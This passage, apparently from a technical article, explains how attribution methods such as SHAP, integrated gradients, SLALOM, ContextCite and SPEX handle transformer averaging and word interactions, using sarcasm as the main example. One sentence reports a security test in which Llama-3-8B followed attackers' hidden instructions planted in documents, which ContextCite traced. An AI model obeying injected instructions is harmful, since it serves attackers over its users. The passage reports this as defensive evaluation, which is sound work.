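The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, is a weighted average of the value vectors, where $v_j$ holds the information taken from token $j$. Averaging more copies of the same vector doesn't make the result larger.

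To see what follows, give a transformer with one layer the text "perfect", then "perfect perfect", and so on up to $k$ copies. Leave out any information about word order. All the copies have the same raw score, so each gets the weight $1/k$. They also have the same value vector $v$, so the head computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\,v = v$$

for every $k$. The rest of the network receives only this vector and the embedding at the position used for classification, which is the embedding of "perfect" in every case. The output is therefore the same for one copy as for fifty. An additive model with a weight $w$ for "perfect" would give $b + kw$, which changes with $k$ unless $w$ is zero.

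The formal result also rules out additive models in which a token's weight depends on its position, unless every token has zero weight after the first position, which makes the function constant or dependent only on the first token. Adding more heads makes no difference, since each head computes an average that is independent of $k$.

Adding more layers doesn't change this either. If every position holds the same vector before a layer, and that vector doesn't depend on the length of the text, then both remain true after the layer. This holds for models like BERT, in which each token attends to the whole text, and for models like GPT-2, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In models like GPT-2, position $i$ averages over $i$ identical vectors instead of $k$, but the average is the same. By induction, the output of the last layer doesn't depend on the length either.

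Leemann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a vocabulary of ten words. Each word had a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the log-odds of a text's label were the sum of its words' weights. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the rule fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output no matter how many times a text repeated "perfect", and changing the number of layers didn't help.

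SHAP then gives the wrong weights. Suppose the output stays at 2.5 for any number of copies of "perfect" and an empty text scores 0. The copies share the 2.5 equally, so "perfect" scores 2.5 when it occurs once and 0.25 per copy when it occurs ten times, although its true weight is always 1.5. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in BERT and GPT-2, with scores too high for short texts and too low for long ones. SHAP describes these models accurately enough, but the models don't follow the rule that generated the data.

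In the example, two copies of "perfect" would score 5 if their effects added up, but they score 2.5, so they have an interaction of −2.5 even though they don't clash. A transformer may show interactions throughout a sincere text because its heads take averages. If someone looking for sarcasm finds an interaction between "love" and "ignored", that isn't by itself evidence that the model has detected the irony.

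### Gaps between the proof and real transformers

Real transformers have information about word order. Many add a positional embedding to each token's vector, so the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical and the proof doesn't apply. Leemann and colleagues reply that, to represent an additive model, the later parts of the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, far beyond what a network of realistic size could memorise. This is not a very strong plausibility argument, because a network doesn't have to memorise every text to learn a general rule for undoing an average.

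Another gap in the proof is that it treats the special token BERT places at the start of every text as an ordinary token, even though it always appears exactly once. With this token, a single layer can come as close to an additive model as you like. Suppose the start token has a value of zero and an exponentiated raw score of 999, against 1 for each ordinary word. One "perfect" then receives a weight of 1/1000, and ten copies together receive 10/1009, which is 9.91 times as much. If a later step multiplies the result by 1000, the model adds up the ten words with an error of less than 1%. A larger score for the start token would make the error smaller still.

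The trained models evidently didn't learn this solution. The BERT models in the experiments had both a start token and positional embeddings, but their outputs barely changed when "perfect" was repeated. The test was harsh, though, because "perfect" made up one word in twenty of the training data, so a run of ten would turn up by chance about once in ten trillion tries.

Additive approximations did better than the proof might suggest on more typical texts from the same artificial data. Leemann and colleagues fitted two models to the outputs of twelve transformers: a linear model, which adds up word weights, and SLALOM, their own formula designed for transformers. SLALOM had the lower mean squared error every time, but the reduction ranged from 72% for a one-layer BERT to only 11% for a two-layer GPT-2, which the linear model described nearly as well.

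The theorem also concerns exact agreement on all texts up to some length, whereas attribution methods usually fit a new additive surrogate to each text. These surrogates can be useful even if no single additive model matches every text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a current method of this kind, which removes random parts of a language model's input, records how the log-odds of the model's response change, and fits a linear model with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Because a response often depends on only a few parts of the input, the fit can succeed with fewer runs than there are parts. The method is a sensible way to find the passage an answer came from, but it is less suited to "I love being ignored", where the expressions matter jointly.

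There is also some evidence that the softmax causes errors in practice. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared LRP scores with removal scores on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and found a correlation of only 0.22. Bypassing the softmax step in the backward pass raised the correlation to 0.52, with most of the gain in the middle and later layers. So the softmax causes much of the disagreement there, but a correlation of 0.52 means that plenty remains.

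The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* replies to this kind of criticism. It accepts many of the objections as guidance for research but calls it "explainability perfectionism" to reject a method until someone has defined exactly what it measures. This is fair when the user can check a score by deleting the word and running the model again, but harder to accept when a moderator has to act on the score alone.

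### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose to replace the single score per word with two. Their surrogate, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model or SLALOM, gives each token $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$. The log-odds for a text are then

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

The value is the output the token would produce on its own. The importance determines how much that value counts when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

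The paper illustrates the formula with the outputs of a BERT with four layers. Setting $v$ to 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", with equal importances, gives the last column:

| Text | BERT | Additive, with a weight for each position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
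| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The additive model can match the first four rows only if "perfect" adds nothing in second place, so it gets the fifth badly wrong. SLALOM gives each word half the weight, so their contributions nearly cancel. If the importance of "worst" were higher by 1, the weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27 and the output would fall to −1.23.

In SLALOM, a word's effect on the output depends on the other words as well as its own value. For example, adding "good", a mildly positive word with a value of 1.0, to "perfect" at equal importance lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.75, because "good" pulls the average down. Giving token $i$ slightly more weight changes the output $F(t)$ at the rate $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F(t))$. The paper derives this expression and then simplifies it to $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$ for ranking words. The simplified score omits the comparison with $F(t)$,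 so it would rank "good" as a positive influence here.

Leemann and colleagues tested how faithful SLALOM is to real models by removing up to ten tokens from real reviews and using each method to predict the change in the output. The version of SLALOM designed for accuracy had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP. Some of that advantage is expected, because SLALOM uses two numbers per word and this version was fitted to texts with up to five words removed, which resemble the test texts.

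SLALOM's advantage disappears when only the ranking of the words counts. One test deletes the highest-ranked words and measures how far the output falls. On film reviews, SHAP scored 0.868 and this version of SLALOM scored 0.866. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 and the same version of SLALOM scored 0.687, though a faster version reached 0.801. So the evidence favours SLALOM for predicting how much the output will change, but SHAP is at least as good at finding the words that matter most.

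The two scores can also reveal odd behaviour in a model. Leemann and colleagues searched a BERT model trained on film reviews for words with high importance and a strongly negative value, and found "somehow", "probably" and "surprised" among them. Four small edits to a review, some of which added words from this list, changed the model's classification from positive to negative while leaving the review's meaning essentially the same.

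SLALOM cannot represent sarcasm, however, because it uses a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged. In the toy model $f$, the two expressions score 1 and 0 alone but −1 together, which no choice of importances can produce. Making "being ignored" negative doesn't help, because if it scores $-c$ alone, the sentence scores $-1-c$, which is still below both individual scores. A sarcasm detector should score each expression low and the pair high, which a weighted average can't do either. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences. A real transformer can produce scores outside the range because its MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to what the attention heads have averaged, a step SLALOM lacks.

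## How do integrated gradients and SHAP behave on sarcastic text?

Integrated gradients and SHAP compare a comment with versions of it that lack some or all of its words. No word is neutral, so anyone using these methods has to choose something to stand in for a missing word, and the scores depend on that choice.

### What stands for a missing word

A language model receives each token as an embedding, so the baseline for integrated gradients is also a list of embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four options: a vector of zeros, the average of all the model's embeddings, the embedding of the padding token (filler that brings short texts up to a common length) and the embedding of the mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word). Sundararajan and colleagues chose zeros because training tends to give unimportant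 words short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural limit.

The scores measure the change from the baseline's output, so that output should be close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured it for baselines made of masks and of padding. With masks, the output was 1.36 for a single token but at most 0.08 for texts of 25 tokens or more. With padding, it never fell below 0.69, so masks are clearly the better choice for longer texts. At ten tokens, about the length of a short Reddit reply, neither output was close to zero: it was 0.48 with masks and 0.97 with padding. If the model's output for such a reply is 2, the scores add up to 1.52 with masks and 1.03 with padding. Integrated gradients also requires choosing a number of steps and a kind of output (probabilities or logits). With two options for each and two baselines, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) has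 eight versions of the method for text.

### Half-words and broken sentences

Halfway along the straight line from zeros to "I love being ignored", every embedding has half its usual length and matches no word. If integrated gradients adds up gradients at 100 evenly spaced points, only the last point is a real text. So two models can agree on every real text and still get different scores, as the toy function $f$ showed.

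*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) addresses the problem by replacing the straight line with a path that stays close to the embeddings of real words. The scores still have the correct total, but searching for nearby words takes a lot of computation. The method also makes only the individual words more realistic, so a string of real words halfway between padding and a sarcastic remark is still unlikely to be a sentence that anyone would write.

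SHAP avoids half-words by keeping or removing each word whole, but it has to run the model on texts full of gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful for a given kind of change if they predict the effects of that change within some tolerance and the changed inputs are valid. For masking, inputs are valid if the model saw masked texts in training. By this definition, gradient methods are unfaithful because they fail to predict the effects, and perturbation methods are unfaithful because they use invalid inputs.

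That conclusion seems too broad for models like BERT, which are trained to fill in masked words and so regularly process text with a few gaps. It is more convincing for Llama and GPT models, which are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. If masking "ignored" lowers such a model's sarcasm score, the unusual input may cause part of the drop.

### A sarcasm detector based on Llama-2

Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, applied both methods to a strong classifier for the politics part of SARC. They fine-tuned 216 versions of Meta's language model Llama-2 on 13,668 labelled replies and tested them on another 3,406. The prompt contained the thread as well as the reply. The best version, with 13 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.835. Without fine-tuning, the chat model of the same size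 scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

That matches the average person's score, although Llama-2 had the harder task, because it judged each reply separately instead of choosing between two.

Layer integrated gradients, which attributes the output to the activations at a chosen layer, mostly credited uninformative tokens, such as the start-of-input token and the line breaks and "##" signs used as delimiters in the prompt.

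The start token carries no information about a particular comment. In Llama-2, tokens don't attend to later ones, so the vector at the first position is the same for every comment. Its score may still be calculated correctly. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the actual vector and the baseline vector, and that difference would be zero if the baseline had kept the start token. A high score implies that the baseline replaced the token, so the method was partly measuring how much the classifier depends on its usual prompt format.

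The delimiter after the reply is different because, at a deeper layer, its vector may already contain information from the whole comment. Attributing the prediction to it would then be accurate but wouldn't help someone who wants to know which words mattered. A simple remedy, at least at the embedding layer, is to use a baseline that replaces only the words of the comment and keeps the start token and delimiters, which then score exactly zero.

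### Sorting errors with SHAP

Gole and Miranskyy also produced SHAP maps for some of the correct and incorrect predictions. The maps colour each token red or blue depending on whether it pushed the output towards or away from a label. One person interpreted the maps and sorted the mistakes into three types.

Some of the model's mistakes were labelling errors. The reply "ummmm, awesome!" looks sarcastic, but its writer didn't add the "/s" tag. Others were contextual errors, in which the model seemed to lack background knowledge. It classified "Cause the whole system is rigged" as sarcastic, although many people sincerely believed this about the 2016 US election. The rest were general errors, in which the model seemed to misinterpret the sarcasm itself. In one, the second word of a sarcastic reply pushed the prediction towards "sarcastic", but the text of the thread outweighed it in the other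 direction. The thread pushed the same way for the sincere reply to the same post, and the model classified that reply correctly.

The dataset matches each sarcastic reply with a sincere reply to the same post, so the thread alone carries no information about the label. If the thread pushes both replies towards "not sarcastic", it pushes the sarcastic one the wrong way. The thread can help only in combination with the reply, and SHAP scores don't show such joint effects separately.

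The error types are based only on one person's reading of the maps. Gole and Miranskyy found no statistical difference between the misclassified comments and the whole test set in length, number of posts or number of named entities. They also report no faithfulness test, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes as the scores predict. The maps are useful for generating hypotheses about the classifier but are weak evidence for them.

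### A joke that depends on a film

In one of the contextual errors, someone replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to the post "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton". Freeman played God in the film *Bruce Almighty*, so the joke is presumably that God has endorsed Clinton and the writer has stopped believing in him. The reply was tagged as sarcastic, but the model classified it as not sarcastic. In the SHAP map, the words about the actor pushed the prediction towards "sarcastic", but the words about atheism pushed it more strongly the other way.

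The input doesn't mention that Freeman played God, and SHAP divides the output only among the tokens the model received. In a model that understood the joke, deleting "Morgan Freeman" would also remove the link to the film, so the name's score would include part of that fact's contribution. Deleting "atheist" would make the link irrelevant, so that word's score would include part of the contribution too.

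Gole and Miranskyy suggest that the model either lacked information about the film or didn't use it. The map is compatible with both explanations, and also with a third, that the model did make the connection but the apparently sincere statement about atheism had more effect on the output. To distinguish between them, you could add a line to the thread saying that Freeman has played God and see whether the output rises, or replace his name with that of an actor who hasn't. The fine-tuned model can only output a label, but you could ask the original Llama-2 which roles Freeman has played.

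Even newer models may fail to combine the information available to them. In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Sun and Guan (2026) compared ten language models with 300 people on 140 test items about irony. The models were more sensitive in the subsidiary inferences, but the people were better at judging whether a remark was ironic overall. High attribution scores for the right cues would therefore not show that a model had combined them.

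### Explaining sarcasm with similar comments

Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, argue that sarcasm needs an alternative to word-level explanations. When a comment conveys sarcasm through an analogy and contains no strongly emotional word, word-level methods may give all the words similar scores, which are of little use to a reader.

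Wen and Rezapour's model compares the whole comment with 20 sarcastic and 20 sincere prototypes, which are typical examples it learns during training. A transformer turns the comment and the post above it into a vector, and the model computes how close this vector is to each prototype. It does something similar for sentiment, handling the openly emotional words separately from the rest of the text. During training, an extra term rewards the model for finding opposite sentiments in the two parts of a sarcastic comment. The final step is a weighted sum of all the similarities. To make a prototype readable, Wen and Rezapour replace it with the nearest comment from the training data.

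One comment on an Australian plan to ban cigarettes for anyone born after 2000 reads "yes, because drug prohibition always work so well". Its closest prototype is "I'm sure that'll stop people from smoking", a reply to news of plain cigarette packaging in Britain. Comparing the two explains the sarcasm better than a score for "well" could. Another of the three nearest prototypes is less helpful because it concerns a siege in Sydney and Australian gun control. The similarities seem to depend at least partly on topic.

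The model reached 82.4% accuracy on the main balanced part of SARC, so the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Without the term for opposite sentiments, it scored 80.2%. The last step only adds, so attribution to prototypes is exact, as it was for words in logistic regression. But a transformer computes the similarities, and its output is as hard to attribute to single words as any other transformer's. Wen and Rezapour use two case studies, in which they highlighted the matching words by hand, to assess how well the explanations represent the model's true reasoning. They didn't test whether the prototypes help people predict the model's decisions.

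### Where single words carry the signal

Word scores do better when the language is explicit. *DMDIntel* (2026) tested several methods on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, by blanking out the highest-scoring words. Removing the words integrated gradients picked caused large drops in accuracy, because the method reliably found the explicit terms. However, it concentrated on a small set of toxic keywords and missed words that mattered only in context. SHAP did similarly well on the film reviews in the previous section, and film reviewers usually state their opinions directly.

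A stricter test gives mixed results even for openly expressed sentiment. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, evaluated integrated gradients and other methods on a Llama and a Mistral model with about eight billion parameters each. They randomly set word embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depended on the attribution scores. Earlier tests of this kind favoured methods that kept more words, so they adjusted the probabilities so that every method kept the same share.

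Integrated gradients beat random scores on all five datasets for both models when the test kept the high-scoring words, but in only five of the ten comparisons when the test removed them. On SST2, the set of sentences from film reviews, it did worse than random in the removal test for both models (0.304 against 0.312, and 0.435 against 0.466). The high-scoring words were useful to the models, but the rest of the sentence often contained enough information to replace them. Huang and Chan add that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text, so the test has some of the same weaknesses as the methods.

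They also show a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several methods picked out "positive" or its neighbours and missed the phrase as a whole. The sentence is sincere, but it has the same structure as the sarcastic one, with one expression reversing another.

### Tracing an answer to its source

The sparse linear surrogates described earlier are probably the best case for additive scores. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses one to find which sentences of a document led a language model to a particular statement. It can fit the surrogate to as few as 32 runs. In each run, every sentence has a one-half chance of being left out.

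In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence document about Antarctica. Only two sentences mattered much, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The number of runs such a fit needs grows in proportion to $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter, which makes the method practical for long documents if $k$ is small.

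Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on question answering and news summaries. They measured how much the statement's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention, gradients and text similarity. It also found more influential sentences than the standard procedure for estimating SHAP values. In a security test, Llama-3-8B followed attackers' hidden instructions in 91 documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* later confirmed on newer models that surrogates of this kind predict the effects of removals better than gradients or average attention do.

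When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the method to single words instead of sentences, the scores were less accurate. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other much more than sentences do. Both are true of "I love being ignored". An article also usually still makes sense without one of its sentences, but removing "ignored" leaves only the fragment "I love being".

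Repeated information makes attribution difficult even at the level of sentences. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents in which a chart and the surrounding text often state the same fact. They hid the location that the benchmark lists as the source, then every copy they knew of. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not the second. The effect is large, though the samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model). ContextCite divides the credit among the copies, so each can look unimportant even though the answer depends on the fact they share. Sarcastic comments can be redundant in the same way, as when "obviously", "totally" and a row of exclamation marks all signal the same attitude.

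A model may also know a fact from training, as with Freeman's film role. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned models on some cybersecurity passages, then gave them questions with a mixture of familiar and new passages. The scores from ContextCite and three other methods didn't reveal which passages were familiar. Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful when they fall because the model already knows the content. Whether they are depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If the model can answer without a passage, a low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will change little, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant.

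### When the scores predict a deletion

Three pairs of expressions show how an additive fit can fail. The table uses the SARC classifier's weights for "obviously" and "totally". The repeated clue is an invented case in which the output is 1 if at least one of two expressions is present and 0 otherwise. The last row is the function $f$. Each prediction comes from the best additive fit to all four combinations of the two expressions being present or absent. The combinations are weighted equally, as in ContextCite's sampling, but the fit omits ContextCite's penalty.

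| Pair | Delete the first: predicted | Delete the first: actual | Delete both: predicted | Delete both: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "obviously", "totally" | −1.79 | −1.79 | −3.18 | −3.18 |
| Repeated clue | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "love", "being ignored" | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The fit correctly predicts the effect of deleting both expressions in every row, but it correctly predicts the effect of deleting only one when the expressions act separately, and not otherwise. It predicts an effect for the repeated clue, where none occurs, and misses the actual effect for "love".

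Per-word scores should therefore predict the effect of deleting words when a few words carry most of the signal, each acts roughly independently, and the remaining text still resembles the training data. Explicit insults and plain praise often come close to meeting these conditions. Words in sarcastic text usually don't act independently, and deleting words from a short comment often leaves text unlike the training data. The scores also can't predict what happens when a user adds a missing fact, because deleting words doesn't test that.

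Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few random removals and checking whether the surrogate predicts their effects. A short comment doesn't require sampling. "I love being ignored" has four words, so keeping or deleting each word gives only sixteen versions, including the full sentence and the empty text, and a classifier can score all of them in moments.

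## Does scoring combinations of words solve the problem?

The toy function $f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2$ is a problem for per-word methods because they have to divide the −2 between "love" and "being ignored". A method that scores combinations can avoid this by giving "love" a score of 1, "being ignored" a score of 0 and the pair a score of −2, which counts only when both expressions are present. These scores produce the correct output for all four texts. But a long text has far more combinations than words, so the practical problem is finding the few that matter.

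### Interaction indices and their cost

An interaction index gives scores to sets of words as well as to single words, up to a maximum size $d$ that the user picks. For two words $i$ and $j$, the basic quantity is

$$\Delta_{ij}f(T) = f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T\cup\{j\}) + f(T),$$

where $T$ is the set of other words that are present. The toy function has no other words, and the formula gives −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. In a longer text the result can depend on $T$, so an index has to average over many choices of $T$. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe a whole family of indices that differ only in the weights they use for this average.

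Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are two well-known indices, and both reduce to ordinary Shapley values when $d = 1$. *TT-FSI* (2026) explains that Faith-Shap picks the scores that make the best surrogate model with sets of up to $d$ words. The best model is the one with the smallest error when nearly complete and nearly empty texts get more weight.

For the toy function with $d = 2$, both indices give 1, 0 and −2. They disagree when a set larger than $d$ has an effect of its own. For example, the sarcasm in the remark about making a doggy bag out of a paper seems to depend on "love", "paper" and "doggy bag" together, because someone who loves a lasagne enough to take it home is probably sincere. Suppose that a model adds 6 to its output only when all three expressions are present. If $d$ is still 2, so that only single expressions and pairs get scores, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 2 and each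 expression 0, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 3 and each expression −1. Both sets of scores add up to 6, and the outputs alone provide no reason to prefer either set. Scoring pairs avoids having to divide a pair's effect between two words, but a triple's effect must still be divided among three pairs. Setting $d = 3$ solves this for triples, but the same problem arises when four expressions matter jointly.

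The amount of computation rises quickly with $d$, because a text of $n$ words has on the order of $n^d$ sets of up to $d$ words. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. Calculating Faith-Shap exactly also requires the output for every version of the text, and a 20-word text has about a million versions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 inputs.

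### The toy function as a sum of parities

A change of notation shows what an additive fit loses. Let $c_i = 1$ when word $i$ is absent and $c_i = -1$ when it is present, so that $x_i = (1-c_i)/2$. Substituting this into the toy function gives

$$f = \frac{1-c_1}{2} - \frac{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}{2} = \frac{c_2 - c_1c_2}{2}.$$

The product $c_1c_2$ is a parity, which equals 1 when an even number of the two expressions is present (both or neither) and −1 when only one is. Any function of which words are present is a sum of such products, each with its own coefficient. Mathematicians call this sum the function's Fourier transform. Here the coefficient is ½ for "being ignored", −½ for the pair and 0 for "love".

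When all texts count equally, the products are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, ¼ + ¼. As found earlier, half of the variance comes from "being ignored" and half from the interaction between the pair. An additive model misses the interaction's half.

The same notation explains why $f$ and its additive twin $g$ have identical Shapley values. Kang and colleagues give the Shapley value in terms of the coefficients $F(S)$:

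$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}} \frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Only sets with an odd number of words appear in the sum. The twin, $g = (c_2-1)/2$, differs from $f$ only in the constant and in the coefficient of the pair, and neither affects any Shapley value. In a text of any length, any number of two-word and four-word parities could be added to a model or removed from it without changing any word's score.

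In a longer text, a pair's coefficient is one quarter of the average of $\Delta_{ij}f(T)$ over all versions of the rest of the text. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes it as a scaled average. The toy function has only one version of the rest, so the pair's coefficient is −2/4, or −½.

### A double negative

Kang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Per-word methods credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although neither is a positive word. To see how this can happen, suppose that a sentiment model outputs 1 for the full sentence, −1 if either "never" or "fails" is masked, and 0 if both are. Unmasking "never" lowers the output by 1 when "fails" is masked and raises it by 2 when "fails" is present. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of these two changes,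 +½, and "fails" gets the same.

Scoring combinations gives −1 to "never", −1 to "fails" and +3 to the two together, which is much closer to how a reader understands the phrase. In the parity expansion, the pair's coefficient is ¾ and each word's is −¼, so the pair accounts for 9/11 (82%) of the variance, which an additive model would miss.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX looks for the large parity coefficients without checking every set. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that most of these belong to small sets.

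The algorithm first draws a random rule that generates 256 related patterns for masking words, runs the model on each, and applies a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This yields 256 sums, and every set of words contributes its coefficient to exactly one of them. A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ sets, so each sum mixes an enormous number of coefficients. But if only a few dozen are large, many sums will contain just one large coefficient plus noise.

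The next step is to find which words that coefficient belongs to. SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain words flipped, meaning masked where they were visible and visible where they were masked. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. In the toy function, flipping "love" turns $-c_1c_2/2$ into $+c_1c_2/2$ but leaves $c_2/2$ alone. Flipping each word in turn would identify the whole set, but it would take as many repetitions as there are words. SPEX instead flips groups of words at once, taking the groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. About 50 group flips are enough for a text of 900 words.

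The pattern of sign changes works like a message sent over a noisy line, so a standard decoding algorithm can recover the set of words even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. In the experiments, the code could handle sets of up to about five words. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient it has found, which may make another one stand out. It uses three random rules in parallel, because two large coefficients that share a sum under one rule will probably fall in different sums under another. It stops when it can't decode any new coefficients.

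The output is a surrogate model,

$$\hat f = \sum_{S\in K} \hat F(S)\prod_{i\in S} c_i,$$

where $K$ is the collection of sets it has found. Fixed formulas convert these coefficients into Shapley values, Faith-Shap scores or plain scores like 1, 0 and −2, with no further runs of the model. Kang and colleagues search for parities because small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients. Converting to the plain score of a five-word set multiplies the coefficients by 32, and their errors with them.

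The main experiments used 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 words and 39,168 for texts of 467 to 973 words. Even 39,168 is a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a long text. But a 14-word reply has only 16,384 versions, so running them all would take fewer runs than the 21,504 used for short texts.

### What the surrogates predict

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three kinds of text. They masked words in film reviews for DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered questions, they masked words in passages from DROP, whose questions involve counting and arithmetic, and sentences in articles from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places.

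They measure faithfulness by $R^2$ on 10,000 random maskings. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average output.

| Input | SPEX | Best per-word method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | too costly |
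| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% over per-word methods on long inputs, of up to about 1,000 words. The interaction indices did nearly as well as SPEX wherever they were feasible to compute, so most of the improvement on short texts comes from scoring combinations rather than from SPEX in particular. SHAP did worse than the per-word methods in the table, with an $R^2$ of −0.25 on reviews of 32 to 63 words. Its scores have to add up to the right total, but that doesn't make them good at predicting the effect of removing words at random.

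The film reviews are the closest of these texts to sarcasm, and per-word scores already explain 60% to 84% of the variance for them. The gap is widest for the short HotpotQA inputs, where answering the question requires combining sentences. A sarcasm detector that compared praise with the situation might behave more like the HotpotQA case, but none of the experiments used sarcastic text.

In a case study, Kang and colleagues rewrote the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the words together led the model to treat the puzzle as the famous version. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative scores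 to many words in the last sentence, which is about the reader not having stretched yet. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is a fairly good check of the scores, because the rest of the puzzle is intact and still makes sense.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using another regularity. When a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets with one word fewer usually do too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of these smaller sets had coefficients among the largest.

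ProxySPEX masks words at random and trains gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to predict the model's outputs. It then computes the parity coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough to match the full ensemble's accuracy. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same faithfulness, and its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive fit.

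The toy function shows why trees suit this task. A tree-building algorithm splits the data on one word or phrase at a time, choosing the split that best separates high outputs from low ones. For $f$, it splits on "being ignored" first, since the average output is 0.5 without the phrase and −0.5 with it. Splitting on "love" next makes every prediction exact. A pure double negative with the output $c_1c_2$ is much harder, because neither word alone changes the average, so a first split on either word doesn't help separate the outputs. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with large sets whose subsets had no effect. ProxySPEX may therefore miss the combinations that are least visible in per-word scores.

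Thies and colleagues point out another weakness of ProxySPEX. It reports the interactions of the trees, not those of the language model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also estimates the interactions in the part of the output that the trees get wrong and adds these as a correction. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX. But the correction gets noisier with each extra word in a set, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, such as the words of a short sarcastic comment.

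Butler and colleagues also scored combinations of attention heads instead of words. They treated 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the inputs and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with random subsets of the heads switched off. When they used interactions to choose which heads to remove, the model lost less accuracy than when they used additive scores. Interactions between heads in the same layer also accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers, so additive scores for single heads are probably least reliable there.

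### Building the groups into the model

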